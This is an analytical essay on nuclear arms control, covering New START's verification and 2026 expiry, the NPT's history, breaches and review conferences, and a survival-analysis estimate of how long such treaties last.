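Under New START, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Up to eight could be at other places, such as storage sites and repair plants. Every six months the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with a serial number for each. They notified each other when any of these moved or changed status, and they shared flight data from a few missile tests a year. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications.

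The inspections and the declarations depended on each other. An inspector who counted the warheads on one missile learned little about the several hundred others unless the inspected country had already declared how many each one carried. A mismatch on a missile chosen at random would then have cast doubt on the whole declaration, so lying about any of them was risky.

### A slow decline

New START's original ten-year term was due to end in February 2021. In his first term Trump held few serious arms control talks with Russia. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he offered a short extension only in the last months of 2020, on condition that Russia accept a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, and Russia refused. Joe Biden became president on January 20, 2021, with 16 days left on the treaty, and agreed with Putin to extend it by five years, the most it allowed.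 The change of government probably kept New START from expiring that year, whereas earlier changes of government had helped to end the ABM Treaty and the INF Treaty.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020, when the United States and Russia agreed to pause them because of the coronavirus pandemic, and they never resumed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States broke off the talks meant to prepare the next treaty. That August, Russia barred American inspectors from its bases. It argued that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace kept Russian inspectors from traveling on equal terms, which the United States denied. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia in noncompliance for refusing inspections and for not meeting to discuss them, but did not accuse it of exceeding the treaty's limits on weapons.

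Putin announced on February 21, 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine before Russia returned to the treaty, and he wanted future talks to cover the British and French arsenals too. The Russian foreign ministry said the country would stay within the treaty's numerical limits, but Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

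After that, nobody outside Russia could confirm its numbers by the means the treaty provided. The Federation of American Scientists notes that successive American reports still found no "large-scale activity" above the limits. The suspicion that Russia slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 came from satellites and other intelligence, so these methods evidently still worked to some extent.

### Fifteen years in force, nine with inspections

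New START was formally in force for 15 years, but it was verified for only about nine or twelve of them, depending on what counts as verification. Inspections stopped in March 2020, and data exchanges stopped in February 2023. Intelligence agencies kept watching throughout, but the United States said that it could no longer verify Russian compliance.

The treaty's ceilings did not apply until February 2018, so there were only a little over two years when the final limits were binding and inspectors could visit. That figure understates what the treaty achieved, because both sides were reducing their forces under inspection before 2018, and the Russians could not have hidden a large buildup for long.

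The inspections stopped first, then the exchange of data, and finally the legal limits, while the number of deployed weapons seems to have changed very little throughout. The United States and Russia had both planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that the limits would hold. Building beyond them would have taken money and time that neither country had to spare, so some of the restraint was probably due more to budgets and production schedules than to law.

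### Who let it expire?

The treaty allowed only one extension, so Trump and Putin could not have extended it again in 2026. They would have needed a new agreement or an informal promise like those of 1977 and the SALT II years. Putin proposed such a promise in September 2025, offering to observe the central limits for one more year, and Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea.

Russia's offer led to no agreement. The Federation of American Scientists found no sign that the United States answered before the deadline, but the Arms Control Association writes that Trump turned the offer down. The news site Axios reported overnight talks on the last day about observing the limits informally, but neither president had approved the idea. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) quotes Trump's post from that day, in which he preferred "a new, improved,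 and modernized Treaty that can last long into the future" to an extension of the old one. A week later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, names two main obstacles to keeping the treaty going: the war in Ukraine and American concern that the US arsenal was too small given China's nuclear buildup.

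The war best explains why nobody was negotiating a successor between 2022 and 2024. For decades American and Soviet or Russian officials had tried to "compartmentalize" arms control, keeping it going despite their other disputes. They never fully succeeded, as the fate of SALT II shows. But in 2023 Russia rejected the principle itself. When the Biden administration offered to talk without preconditions, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov answered that the United States could not pick the issues that interested it and ignore the rest. Two days before New START expired, he was still asking for "far-reaching shifts" in American policy toward Russia as a whole.

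The war is a weaker explanation for what happened at the end. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine when Putin made his offer, and he had evidently stopped demanding that the United States abandon Ukraine first, at least as a condition for a one-year promise. By then most of the hesitation was American, and China seems to explain it better than the war does.

Concern about China extended beyond Trump. The Federation of American Scientists recalls that in 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended a broad range of options for expanding the arsenal, and that in 2024 a senior Biden official, Pranay Vaddi, said the United States might need to deploy more warheads in the coming years if its adversaries continued on their course. Some members of Congress objected that Russia could not be trusted. They called Biden's extension "naive" and argued that an unenforceable agreement only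 undermined American security.

Even so, the United States could have agreed to a one-year promise. China had far fewer than 1,550 warheads in 2025 (most estimates were around 600), so another year at the old limits would hardly have left the United States outgunned. The case for refusing was that, without inspections, the United States would limit its own forces while learning little about Russia's, and Russia and China would be under less pressure to negotiate something better. That argument is coherent, but it depended on negotiations following, and none did. The administration had made them harder by cutting funding for the offices at the State Department and elsewhere that would have prepared for them.

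New START's fixed term made it easier for the treaty to lapse without a replacement. To leave the ABM Treaty, Bush had to give notice and then wait while critics attacked the decision. In 2026 Trump could let the last limits on the Russian arsenal end by doing nothing. Drafters sometimes prefer a fixed term because it forces governments to update an agreement, but that works only if the parties are still talking to each other when the term ends. Nobody can know fifteen years ahead whether they will be.

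### Two powers or three

After New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China, but China has refused. On October 16, 2026, its foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated that China's nuclear forces are on a completely different scale from those of the United States and Russia. According to Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026), she concluded that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. In China's view, the countries with huge arsenals should cut theirs first.

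The Chinese argument is self-serving, but it points to a real difficulty. SALT and START worked with equal or nearly equal ceilings because the two sides had arsenals of similar size. An equal ceiling for three would either permit China to more than double its arsenal or require cuts that neither of the others has contemplated. An unequal ceiling would require China to agree in writing to permanent inferiority. The United States wants enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, and Russia wants to match the United States, so a number that satisfies one country tends to alarm another. Perry World House thinks that rebuilding the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to work with three such powers.

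It is also unclear what the United States would give China in return. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that it could give up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense, which would include interceptors in space. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar bargain in 1972, when they limited their defenses and their missiles together. China would probably want more than limits on missile defense, since it suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

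A new treaty could not rely on inspectors either. The same group finds it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's bases soon. One of its researchers has helped design a substitute, in which states would let satellites count their launchers and track their bombers. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so limits checked this way would have to be cruder than New START's.

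### The Shenzhen summit

A month before Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the Americans wanted to talk about nuclear disarmament, the Chinese did not, and Russia was ready for either (Карпенко, *Песков*, 2026). The three leaders met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Their declaration has four short points, ranging from United Nations reform to supplies of refined petroleum (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The last reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

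The declaration sets no limits and no date for the dialogue. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin acknowledged that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The Arms Control Association points out that the same three countries signed a stronger statement with Britain and France in 2022, which named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five countries have also held a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

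The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three. But he also said, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026), that the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer. Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026) reports that on November 25 Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said diplomats would keep working on what the leaders had discussed, but that no three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet.

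Before the summit, some had hoped for something more specific on artificial intelligence. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals. Negotiators had reportedly turned to the subject because they could not agree on Ukraine and North Korea. The declaration does not mention AI.

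The United States and China did reach some kind of understanding by themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He did not mention nuclear weapons or Russia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader but not entirely new. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

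Perry World House sees more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on most other nuclear or AI questions. That may be right, partly because no government is eager to let a machine start a nuclear war, so each would give up little by promising not to. Checking the promise would be much harder than counting missiles, since inspectors would have to look inside the command systems that nuclear powers guard most closely.

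## Why has the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived, and how well has it held?

The NPT entered into force in March 1970, before the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit their own strategic weapons, and it has outlasted every limit they later set on those weapons. At 56, it is nearly twice as old as the ABM and INF treaties were when they ended. But a treaty can stay in force while some members break it, or while the states that most want the forbidden weapons never join, so the NPT's age does not show that it has worked.

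### The bargain of 1968

American and Soviet negotiators started serious work on the treaty in Geneva in 1965. Both governments expected many more countries to build nuclear weapons, and neither wanted that. The treaty they completed in 1968 allowed five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons but prohibited them from helping others get them. All other members gave up the right to acquire any.

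The members without nuclear weapons also had to accept inspections, which the treaty did not require of the five. In exchange they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and all parties promised in Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline. India considered these terms discriminatory and has never joined.

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that the early treaty was "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out, and several had active weapons programs. But membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975 and is now 191.

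The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, carries out the inspections. Under a basic agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors then measure the material, seal containers and install cameras to check that none of it goes missing. The agency estimates that 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a weapon, as could highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

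This system works fairly well for material a state has declared, but it originally gave inspectors little chance of finding what a state had hidden. After Iraq's secret program came to light in 1991, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and quicker access. The protocol is voluntary and is in force in about 140 states.

Even perfect inspections would leave a gap, because the treaty allows members to enrich uranium and separate plutonium from used reactor fuel for peaceful purposes. A member can therefore come very close to a weapon without breaking any rule. Robichaud thinks Iran might already have succeeded if it had been patient and put off work on the weapon itself.

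### The decision of 1995

The negotiators gave the NPT an initial term of 25 years because some industrial countries, including Italy and West Germany, were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons forever under an untested agreement. The parties would then hold a conference to decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority could decide for everyone, and no parliament would have to ratify the treaty again. That made the NPT much easier to extend than New START, which needed the agreement of both presidents.

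The conference met in New York in the spring of 1995 and extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers accepted principles on disarmament and a stronger review process. They promised to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996, to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. The conference also called for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which mattered a great deal to Arab states because Israel had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT.

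The nuclear powers kept only some of these promises. Negotiators finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) counts nine states that still have to ratify it, including China, Russia and the United States. Governments have never seriously negotiated the ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. The nuclear powers made more progress on reducing their arsenals. The two superpowers held about 57,000 warheads when the Cold War ended and have since cut that number by roughly four-fifths.

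The states without nuclear weapons gave up most of their leverage when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, because they could no longer threaten to let it run out. They have insisted ever since that the extension does not give the five recognized nuclear-weapon states a right to keep their weapons indefinitely. An early draft at the 2026 review conference included this principle, but according to the United Nations, the last version did not.

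### Six breaches and one exit

The IAEA's board has found six members in breach of their inspection agreements.

| State | Member since | Breach | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1970 | Secret weapons program | UN teams searched the country after the 1991 Gulf War | The teams destroyed the program |
| Romania | 1970 | Secret separation of a little plutonium | A new government told the IAEA in 1992 | The work had already stopped |
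| North Korea | 1985 | Undeclared plutonium | Inspectors' samples contradicted its declaration in 1992 | It left the treaty and built weapons |
| Libya | 1975 | Secret enrichment program | Western intelligence services followed its suppliers | It gave up the program in 2003 |
| Iran | 1970 | Undeclared nuclear material and activities | An exile group revealed hidden sites in 2002 | Unresolved |
| Syria | 1970 | Undeclared reactor | Israeli intelligence found it | Israel bombed it in 2007 |

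Six cases is a small number for a treaty with 191 parties. However, regular IAEA inspections played the leading part in exposing only one of them, North Korea's, so others may have gone unnoticed. Inspecting declared plants still makes cheating harder, because a government has to build secret ones, which is slower and more expensive. This may have discouraged some countries from trying, but there's no good way to count them.

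North Korea is the only state that has left the treaty. It joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, and they soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two suspicious sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and two civil reactors.

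That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The other parties have never formally decided whether the withdrawal was valid, and the count of 191 still includes North Korea.

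India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. The only other state that has never joined is South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. Since the treaty entered into force, four countries have built their first nuclear weapons: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads and joined the treaty in 1991.

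*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This seems true, but it is a narrow claim. North Korea separated plutonium while it was a member and built nuclear weapons after leaving.

### Nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five

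In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the NPT recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Many people credit the treaty for the difference.

Kennedy had based the warning on a secret study by the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, which Robichaud describes. McNamara thought that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa built its weapons some years later, so four of the eight eventually acquired them. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also did.

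The gap between the forecasts and the outcome is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved, because most forecasters of the time assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build one had yet resisted the temptation. The assumption was reasonable given the handful of cases, but it turned out to be wrong about most countries.

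Analysts also kept overestimating the spread of nuclear weapons after the treaty was in force. In 1975 the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to build them, but only three countries have acquired any since India's test. The CIA knew about the treaty, so its overestimate can't be evidence of the treaty's effect unless the CIA badly underrated that effect. The same kind of mistake probably explains at least part of the gap between earlier forecasts and what happened.

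### Did the treaty itself restrain anyone?

Members of the NPT have built far fewer weapons than non-members, but that might only be because of who joined. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want a bomb and stay out, while the other 90 join. If five of the ten then build one, half of the non-members will have nuclear weapons and none of the members will, even though the treaty changed no government's plans.

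Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in a 2016 statistical study. They corrected for differences in how inclined states were to join the treaty and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's summary, they argue that inspections and reporting make it easier for states to see what others are doing, which makes cheating riskier, and that domestic politics also helps hold a government to a treaty.

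Other researchers have reached different conclusions. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* refers to 13 quantitative studies with varied results, and discusses whether such data can answer the question at all. There are good reasons for doubt. Very few countries have built nuclear weapons since 1970, so reclassifying one or two cases could change a result. Nearly every state has now joined the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison. Correcting for selection also requires measuring what made states join, and researchers cannot observe a government's private interest in the bomb.

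South Korea shows how hard it is to isolate the treaty's effect in a single case. It ratified the NPT in 1975, after the United States had discovered its secret weapons program and begun pressing it to stop. It did stop, and the threat of losing American support probably mattered more than the treaty, although the treaty gave the United States something definite to demand.

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) centers on this kind of pressure. It describes the regime as partly a cartel run by the two superpowers. Each had learned that new nuclear states disrupted its alliances, so they colluded to force reluctant countries to comply. Neither could easily have done this alone, because a country under pressure from one could have turned to the other for help. But coercion takes substantial resources, so the superpowers could use it only if most states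 complied willingly. The bargain over civil technology and disarmament was meant to persuade them to.

As evidence for the theory, Coe and Vaynman document how the superpowers cooperated in negotiating and enforcing the NPT. The data they collected on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply also supported it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies.

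If the superpowers also put pressure on states outside the treaty, then members and non-members were both under restraint, and comparing them will understate what the whole regime did. That makes the conclusion plausible, but it is a claim about the whole regime, which includes export controls, alliances and threats as well as the treaty. The treaty's own contribution could be anything from essential to fairly small. There would probably be more than nine nuclear powers without the regime, but nobody can say with any confidence how many more.

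### Why has it lasted?

One difference from the ABM and INF treaties is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has many more parties. The ABM Treaty ended when the United States left, whereas North Korea's exit left every other member bound. That exit was a fairly demanding test, because North Korea has since tested six bombs and its neighbors had more reason than anyone to leave too, but Japan and South Korea both stayed.

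Japan and South Korea could safely stay in the treaty partly because the United States had promised to defend them. Such guarantees explain a good deal, but they can't be the whole explanation. Four countries on McNamara's list never built nuclear weapons, and three of them (Australia, Japan and West Germany) were American allies. The Soviet Union likewise kept its own allies from getting the bomb. But Sweden was neutral, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without a comparable promise from anyone.

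Access to civil nuclear technology is a weaker explanation. Only about thirty countries have nuclear power plants, so most members have never made much use of it. States outside the treaty have also obtained it. In 2008 the main exporting countries exempted India from their rule against selling reactors and fuel to states that keep some nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The promise of access probably mattered more in the 1960s, when many governments expected to depend on nuclear power.

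Robichaud gives the most weight to countries' own decisions. Most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a bomb, decided against it and kept to that decision. The United States and other exporters discouraged them with sanctions and export controls, alliances gave them less reason to want a bomb, and a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons gradually took hold. If this is right, the treaty has lasted partly because it forbids something that most of its members don't want to do. It is still useful to them because it lets each see that its neighbors have made the same choice. But on this account the treaty has rarely had to restrain a determined state, and it failed to restrain North Korea.

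Some governments that broke the rules were able to return to compliance without much humiliation. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that this is an unexpected benefit of nuclear technology having both peaceful and military uses. A government caught with a suspicious plant can claim that it was always for electricity or research, then give it up without admitting anything. The Soviet Union had no such way out over the Krasnoyarsk radar after its claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space failed. The same ambiguity also helps cheaters before they are caught.

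The most important difference, however, is probably what the strongest states had to give up. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START limited the weapons of the United States and Russia, and each ended when at least one of them no longer wanted the limits. The NPT does not limit their arsenals, though it requires them to negotiate on disarmament, with no deadline. Kimball writes that none of the five nuclear-weapon states under the treaty can credibly claim to be meeting this requirement. These states also benefit from the treaty because it restricts nearly every other country.

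The United States and the Soviet Union protected the treaty even when relations between them were bad. By the 1985 review conference, their arsenals were close to their peak, and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA inspection. The two countries still worked together to get an agreed result, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

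One treaty is too few to show how much each of these causes contributed, and several of them depend on each other. But the NPT's long life is only weak evidence that the most powerful states would accept limits on themselves for as long, which matters for anyone proposing a similar bargain on AI. The NPT is also a censored case because it is still in force, so an estimate of how long treaties last can use only the fact that it has lasted at least 56 years.

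### Three failed conferences

The parties review the treaty about every five years and must agree on any outcome by consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) explains that the last three conferences failed for different reasons. In 2015 the United States objected to a plan for a conference on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops were occupying.

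In May 2026 the main dispute was over the sentence "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the document forward, so no country had to block it publicly.

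Only four of the eleven review conferences since 1975 have produced an agreed review of the treaty, and the 1995 conference, which made the treaty permanent, was not one of them. But the latest failure was the third in a row, which had never happened before. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, noted afterward that the members' legal obligations remain. Hassan Elbahtimy, who watched the final day, rejects the argument that agreed documents don't matter much. Elbahtimy (2026) argues in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that treaties get their strength from their members' continued acceptance and investment, and that this treaty's members no longer agree even on what it is about.

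The five nuclear powers were divided over Iran and Ukraine, but according to Flatoff and Kimball, they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The final version contained only a request that they engage in "constructive dialogue" that could "facilitate future arms control discussions". This looks like half of the collusion that Coe and Vaynman described. The great powers still defend their privileges together, but they no longer cooperate reliably in making other states comply. If the theory is correct, the regime depends more on that cooperation than on conference documents.

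### Iran

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its obligations, mainly because it had never explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The two countries attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026.

Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, which include its three enrichment plants. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent before the first attacks. This stock contains up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes, but cannot verify, that more than 200 kilograms of the material are still at one site.

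On September 9, 2026, the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and since both can veto Council action, the Council is unlikely to do much.

Members of Iran's parliament responded with bills to leave the NPT, nine of them by November 9, according to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az. One member, Mojtaba Zolnouri, claimed that attackers were using information from IAEA inspections to choose their targets. He offered no proof, but governments that only suspect this will be less willing to let inspectors in. Another member called withdrawal a "serious national demand," according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran*, 2026).

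Iran's parliament cannot decide by itself to leave the treaty. On November 23 Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its national security committee, said that members would urgently pass a bill once the country's leadership decided to leave, Haqqin.az reported. The leadership had evidently not yet decided. In September another committee member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, had said that senior officials had directed that Iran stay, according to the Egyptian outlet Vetogate.

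Ardestani thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could do harm. A government that gives three months' notice of withdrawal tells its enemies roughly how long they have to attack before its obligations end. It may do better to remain a member and keep the inspectors out. Iraq stayed in the NPT after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and then ran the secret program that inspectors missed for years.

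If Iran left, the treaty would still bind its other members, as it did after North Korea's exit. The greater danger is that other countries in the region would follow Iran out. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would get a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran developed one.

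## How long do such limits last when the record is turned into a number?

The dates of the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, New START and the NPT are enough for a rough estimate of how likely such a treaty is to lapse in any one year. That yearly figure gives the chance of a treaty lasting ten years, or a hundred. The method comes from survival analysis, a branch of statistics used in medicine and engineering to study how long patients live and machines run.

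### From a yearly risk to a chance of lasting

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that a treaty still in force will lapse in a given year. A treaty has to survive each year to reach the next, so its chance of lasting a given number of years is its yearly chances of survival multiplied together.

If h stays the same, the chance that a treaty is still in force t years after it began is

S(t) = exp(−ht),

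where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. At 2 percent a year, S is 82 percent after ten years and 14 percent after a hundred. The half-life is the time by which a treaty has had an even chance of lapsing. It equals ln 2 / h, or 0.693 divided by the hazard rate, which is about 35 years at 2 percent. The average life is longer (1/h, or 50 years) because a few treaties last a very long time.

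A constant hazard rate implies that a treaty is no safer in its fortieth year than in its first. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) gives the example of a radioactive particle, whose expected remaining life does not depend on its age. Treaties are not much like radioactive particles, but a more complicated model would have more numbers to estimate, and four treaties are barely enough to estimate one.

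### How to count a treaty that has not ended

The NPT is a censored case, since it is still in force after 56.8 years. Political scientists face the same problem in studying how long peace lasts, because many countries are still at peace when the data stop. *Every Story Has a Beginning, Middle, and an End* (Chiba, Metternich and Ward, 2013) handles this with a method that checks, for each country in each period, whether it was at risk of war and whether war broke out. A country that stayed at peace throughout still contributes information about every period it has in the data.

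Counted as censored, the NPT contributes 56.8 years in which a treaty could have lapsed and did not, and the average treaty life comes out at 44 years. Dropping the NPT because its final length is unknown leaves only the treaties that ended, which makes treaties look too fragile and lowers the average to 25 years. Wrongly treating the NPT as having lapsed in December 2026 gives an average of 33 years.

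### Three lapses in 133 treaty-years

The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* and *New START at a Glance* give the exact dates for those two treaties, and the U.S. Department of Defense gives them for the INF Treaty.

| Treaty | Entered into force | Ended | Years in force | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | October 3, 1972 | June 13, 2002 | 29.7 | 1 |
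| INF Treaty | June 1, 1988 | August 2, 2019 | 31.2 | 1 |
| New START | February 5, 2011 | February 5, 2026 | 15.0 | 1 |
| NPT | March 5, 1970 | Still in force in December 2026 | 56.8 | 0 |
| Total | | | 132.6 | 3 |

(The years add up to 132.6 before rounding.)

The best estimate of the hazard rate is the number of lapses divided by the number of treaty-years, 3/132.6, or about 2.3 percent a year. If the true rate is h, the probability of this record is proportional to h³ × exp(−132.6h), where each lapse contributes a factor of h and the exponential is the chance of getting through all the years in which nothing lapsed. This probability is highest when h is 3/132.6.

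An annual failure rate of 2.3 percent means a half-life of about 31 years. At that rate, a limit has an 80 percent chance of lasting ten years and about a 10 percent chance of lasting a century.

Three lapses is a very small number, and chance alone could easily have made it one or six. The 95 percent interval for the lapse rate runs from roughly 0.5 to 6.6 percent a year. At the low rate, three or more lapses would have had only a 2.5 percent chance of occurring in 132.6 treaty-years, and at the high rate, three or fewer would have been equally unlikely. A treaty's chance of lasting a century is 63 percent at the low rate and about 0.1 percent at the high rate. The half-life could be as long as 150 years or as short as ten.

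Even this interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the three lapses were independent. The same two powers made all three treaties, and the end of the ABM Treaty contributed to the end of the INF Treaty. But the end of one treaty did not always lead to the end of another. According to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union had declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be a reason to leave START I. Russia stayed in START I when the United States withdrew.

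### What the answer depends on

The estimate also depends on judgment calls, such as what counts as one regime and what counts as its end. The estimated chance that a regime lasts a century ranges from 0.2 to 40 percent across some reasonable ways of counting.

| What is counted | Lapses | Treaty-years | Hazard rate per year | Half-life in years | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
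| The four treaties | 3 | 132.6 | 2.3% | 31 | 10% |
| The same without the NPT | 3 | 75.9 | 4.0% | 18 | 2% |
| The four treaties plus SALT I, START I and the Moscow Treaty | 5 | 160.3 | 3.1% | 22 | 4% |
| All American-Russian limits as one regime, plus the NPT | 1 | 110.1 | 0.9% | 76 | 40% |
| Working life, lenient | 3 | 118.5 | 2.5% | 27 | 8% |
| Working life, strict | 4 | 66 | 6.1% | 11 | 0.2% |
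| Withdrawals only | 2 | 132.6 | 1.5% | 46 | 22% |

There is a reasonable case for leaving out the NPT, though not because it is still in force. The NPT does not limit the arsenals of the strongest states, so it may belong to a different reference class from the other three. If it had faced the same 4 percent annual hazard rate as the others, it would have had an 11 percent chance of reaching its present age. That chance is low, but not low enough to prove that the NPT is different, so the case for separating it depends on the political reasons, which are strong.

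The Konrad Adenauer Foundation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) treaty entered into force* describes the two superpowers' first negotiations over defenses and offensive weapons as two parallel tracks, so all their later limits can count as one regime. At least one of these treaties was in force every day from October 1972 until New START expired, so the regime lasted 53.3 years. Together with the NPT, that makes one lapse in 110 combined years. At that rate, a regime has a 40 percent chance of lasting a century.

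With only one lapse in the record, the 95 percent interval for the chance that a limit lasts a century now runs from under 1 percent to 98 percent.

Counting the chain as one regime also means that it survives as long as any limit remains, however little that limit covers. Even the 17 years without a treaty cap on offensive forces count as survival. Counting each treaty separately, by contrast, treats a planned replacement as a failure. Chiba and colleagues argue that the lengths of neighboring periods of war and peace depend on each other, since each side acts with the next period in mind. The same is probably true of treaties. Letting START I expire in 2009 was easier because both governments expected New START soon.

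The INF Treaty worked for about 20 years and New START for 12, counted leniently, with the Krasnoyarsk radar left out because the Soviet Union corrected that breach. Counting working life instead of time in force makes little difference, because it removes only about 14 treaty-years.

A strict count treats a treaty as working only until the first serious breach or the end of inspections. By that count, the INF Treaty worked for 13 years, New START for nine, and the ABM Treaty for 11, until the Krasnoyarsk radar was discovered. The NPT worked for 33 years, until North Korea left in 2003. The half-life falls to 11 years. This count is probably too harsh on the ABM Treaty and the NPT, because both continued to restrain other behavior.

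**Scheduled expiry.** A constant hazard rate fits New START poorly, because the treaty could expire only on a date known in advance. In such cases, statisticians estimate a separate rate for each kind of ending. New START then counts as a treaty that lasted 15 years without a withdrawal. Two withdrawals in 132.6 treaty-years give a withdrawal rate of 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, a treaty with no end date would have a 22 percent chance of lasting a century.

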